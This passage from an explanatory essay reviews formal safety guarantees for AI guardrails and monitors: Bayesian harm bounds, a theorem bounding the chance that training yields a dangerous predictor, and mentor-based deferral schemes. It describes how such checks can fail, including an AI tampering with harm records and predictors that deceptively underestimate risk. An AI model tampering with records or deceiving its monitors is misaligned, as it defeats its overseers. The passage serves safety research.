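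Suppose δ is 1% and a monitor gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, a constant risk of 0.02 and a constant risk of 0.005. With C = 100, the operator blocks everything until the weight of the 0.02 hypothesis falls to about 0.5%. If the true risk is 0.005, this takes about 650 requests on average and adds about 325 to the total loss. If the true risk is 0.02, the operator has at most a 1% chance of ever allowing a request.

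With α below about 2^-20, this rule would also have stopped all five disasters in the earlier example, because before each disaster, some model with about that much weight predicted it. But in a richer class, such a low α could let in a huge number of hypotheses that wrongly predict disaster. If nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done, the data may never rule out those hypotheses.

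If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule eventually works. The guardrail chooses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After enough data, no hypothesis has more weight than the true one, so the chosen hypothesis must predict at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a ten-option bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The bandit exploded if a reward was too high, which happened half the time with the option that had the best average reward. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked almost nothing, and the agent often died early. At values in between, the guardrail did about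 as well as one that used the ordinary Bayesian average. The test favoured the average because the researchers drew the true rewards from the agent's own prior.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If each of the 25 steps in an episode carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of an explosion during the episode is 93%.

The records of harm in the data could also be wrong. The hypotheses "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the first case where one is true and the other is false. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as harm, so that a guardrail could block the first attempt.

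*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes similar caution about what safety rules mean. Its guardrail could block an action if harm is plausible under at least one reasonable interpretation of the rules. It could also reject questions about situations to which it assigns almost zero probability, since probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

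### Could training produce a dangerous predictor?

A real guardrail would use a trained network that only approximates the Bayesian posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the predicted log odds of harm by a set amount or more. A network is dangerous in this sense if deploying it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log odds of harm by too much overall.

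To state the theorem, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let r be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let k be the largest factor by which training can raise a band's share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ k · r

If r is one in a billion and k is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give no measured values for either factor. They argue that r is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and they expect k to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Given a limit on k, the theorem follows from simple algebra, so how much it guarantees depends on these arguments.

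The arguments are most convincing for elaborate deception. They do not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause, or honest errors due to a lack of data. Bengio and colleagues also describe how to test the claim that r is small by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it.

The theorem measures harm under the ideal posterior instead of the true process. The model class therefore doesn't need to contain a true model, but the guarantee doesn't protect against a danger if the posterior assigns it too little probability.

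The same increase in log odds can also produce very different increases in expected loss, depending on the initial risk. Doubling the odds turns a risk of one in a million into two in a million, and a risk of 10% into about 18%. With C = 1,000,000, the extra expected loss is 1 in the first case and about 82,000 in the second. Small increases can also add up. If 1,000 releases each raise the log odds by 0.01, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the whole deployment is safe under the ideal posterior.

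### When waiting is unsafe

The guarantees differ in who provides help, what happens until help arrives, and whether the truth has to be in the class.

| Method | Who answers queries | What happens instead of the learner's action | Must the truth be in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | Demonstrator | The demonstrator chooses | Yes |
| Kosoy's algorithm | User | The learner waits for an answer | Yes, with a known minimum weight |
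| Agent that avoids novelty | Mentor | The mentor acts | Only for the limits on hand-overs and regret |
| Survival products | Mentor | The mentor chooses | Yes, the mentor's policy |
| Pessimistic harm bound (2024) | Nobody | The guardrail blocks the action | Yes |
| Guarded predictor (2026) | Nobody | The system withholds its prediction | No, but harm is judged by the posterior |

Kosoy's algorithm assumes that querying never makes a safe situation unsafe, and the 2026 theorem similarly assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice. Waiting is usually safe for the monitor, because a reviewer can look at a blocked request later, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely stop until someone answers.

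A mentor who takes over immediately avoids the delay, but may inherit a situation they would never have created. A driver with a perfect record might still crash if a self-driving car hands over control halfway through a bad turn. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee depends on mentors avoiding disasters even after other policies have acted.

Christiano, replying to Kosoy, raised the possibility that many systems might also need help at the same time. Suppose a million copies of a system each need help in 0.1% of situations. If their difficulties are unrelated, about 1,000 copies will be waiting at any moment, and a large enough staff could answer them. But a new kind of event that affects every copy could stop all million at once, perhaps when people depend on them most. The limits on queries apply to one learner's requests over time, so they do not prevent many copies from needing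 help at once.
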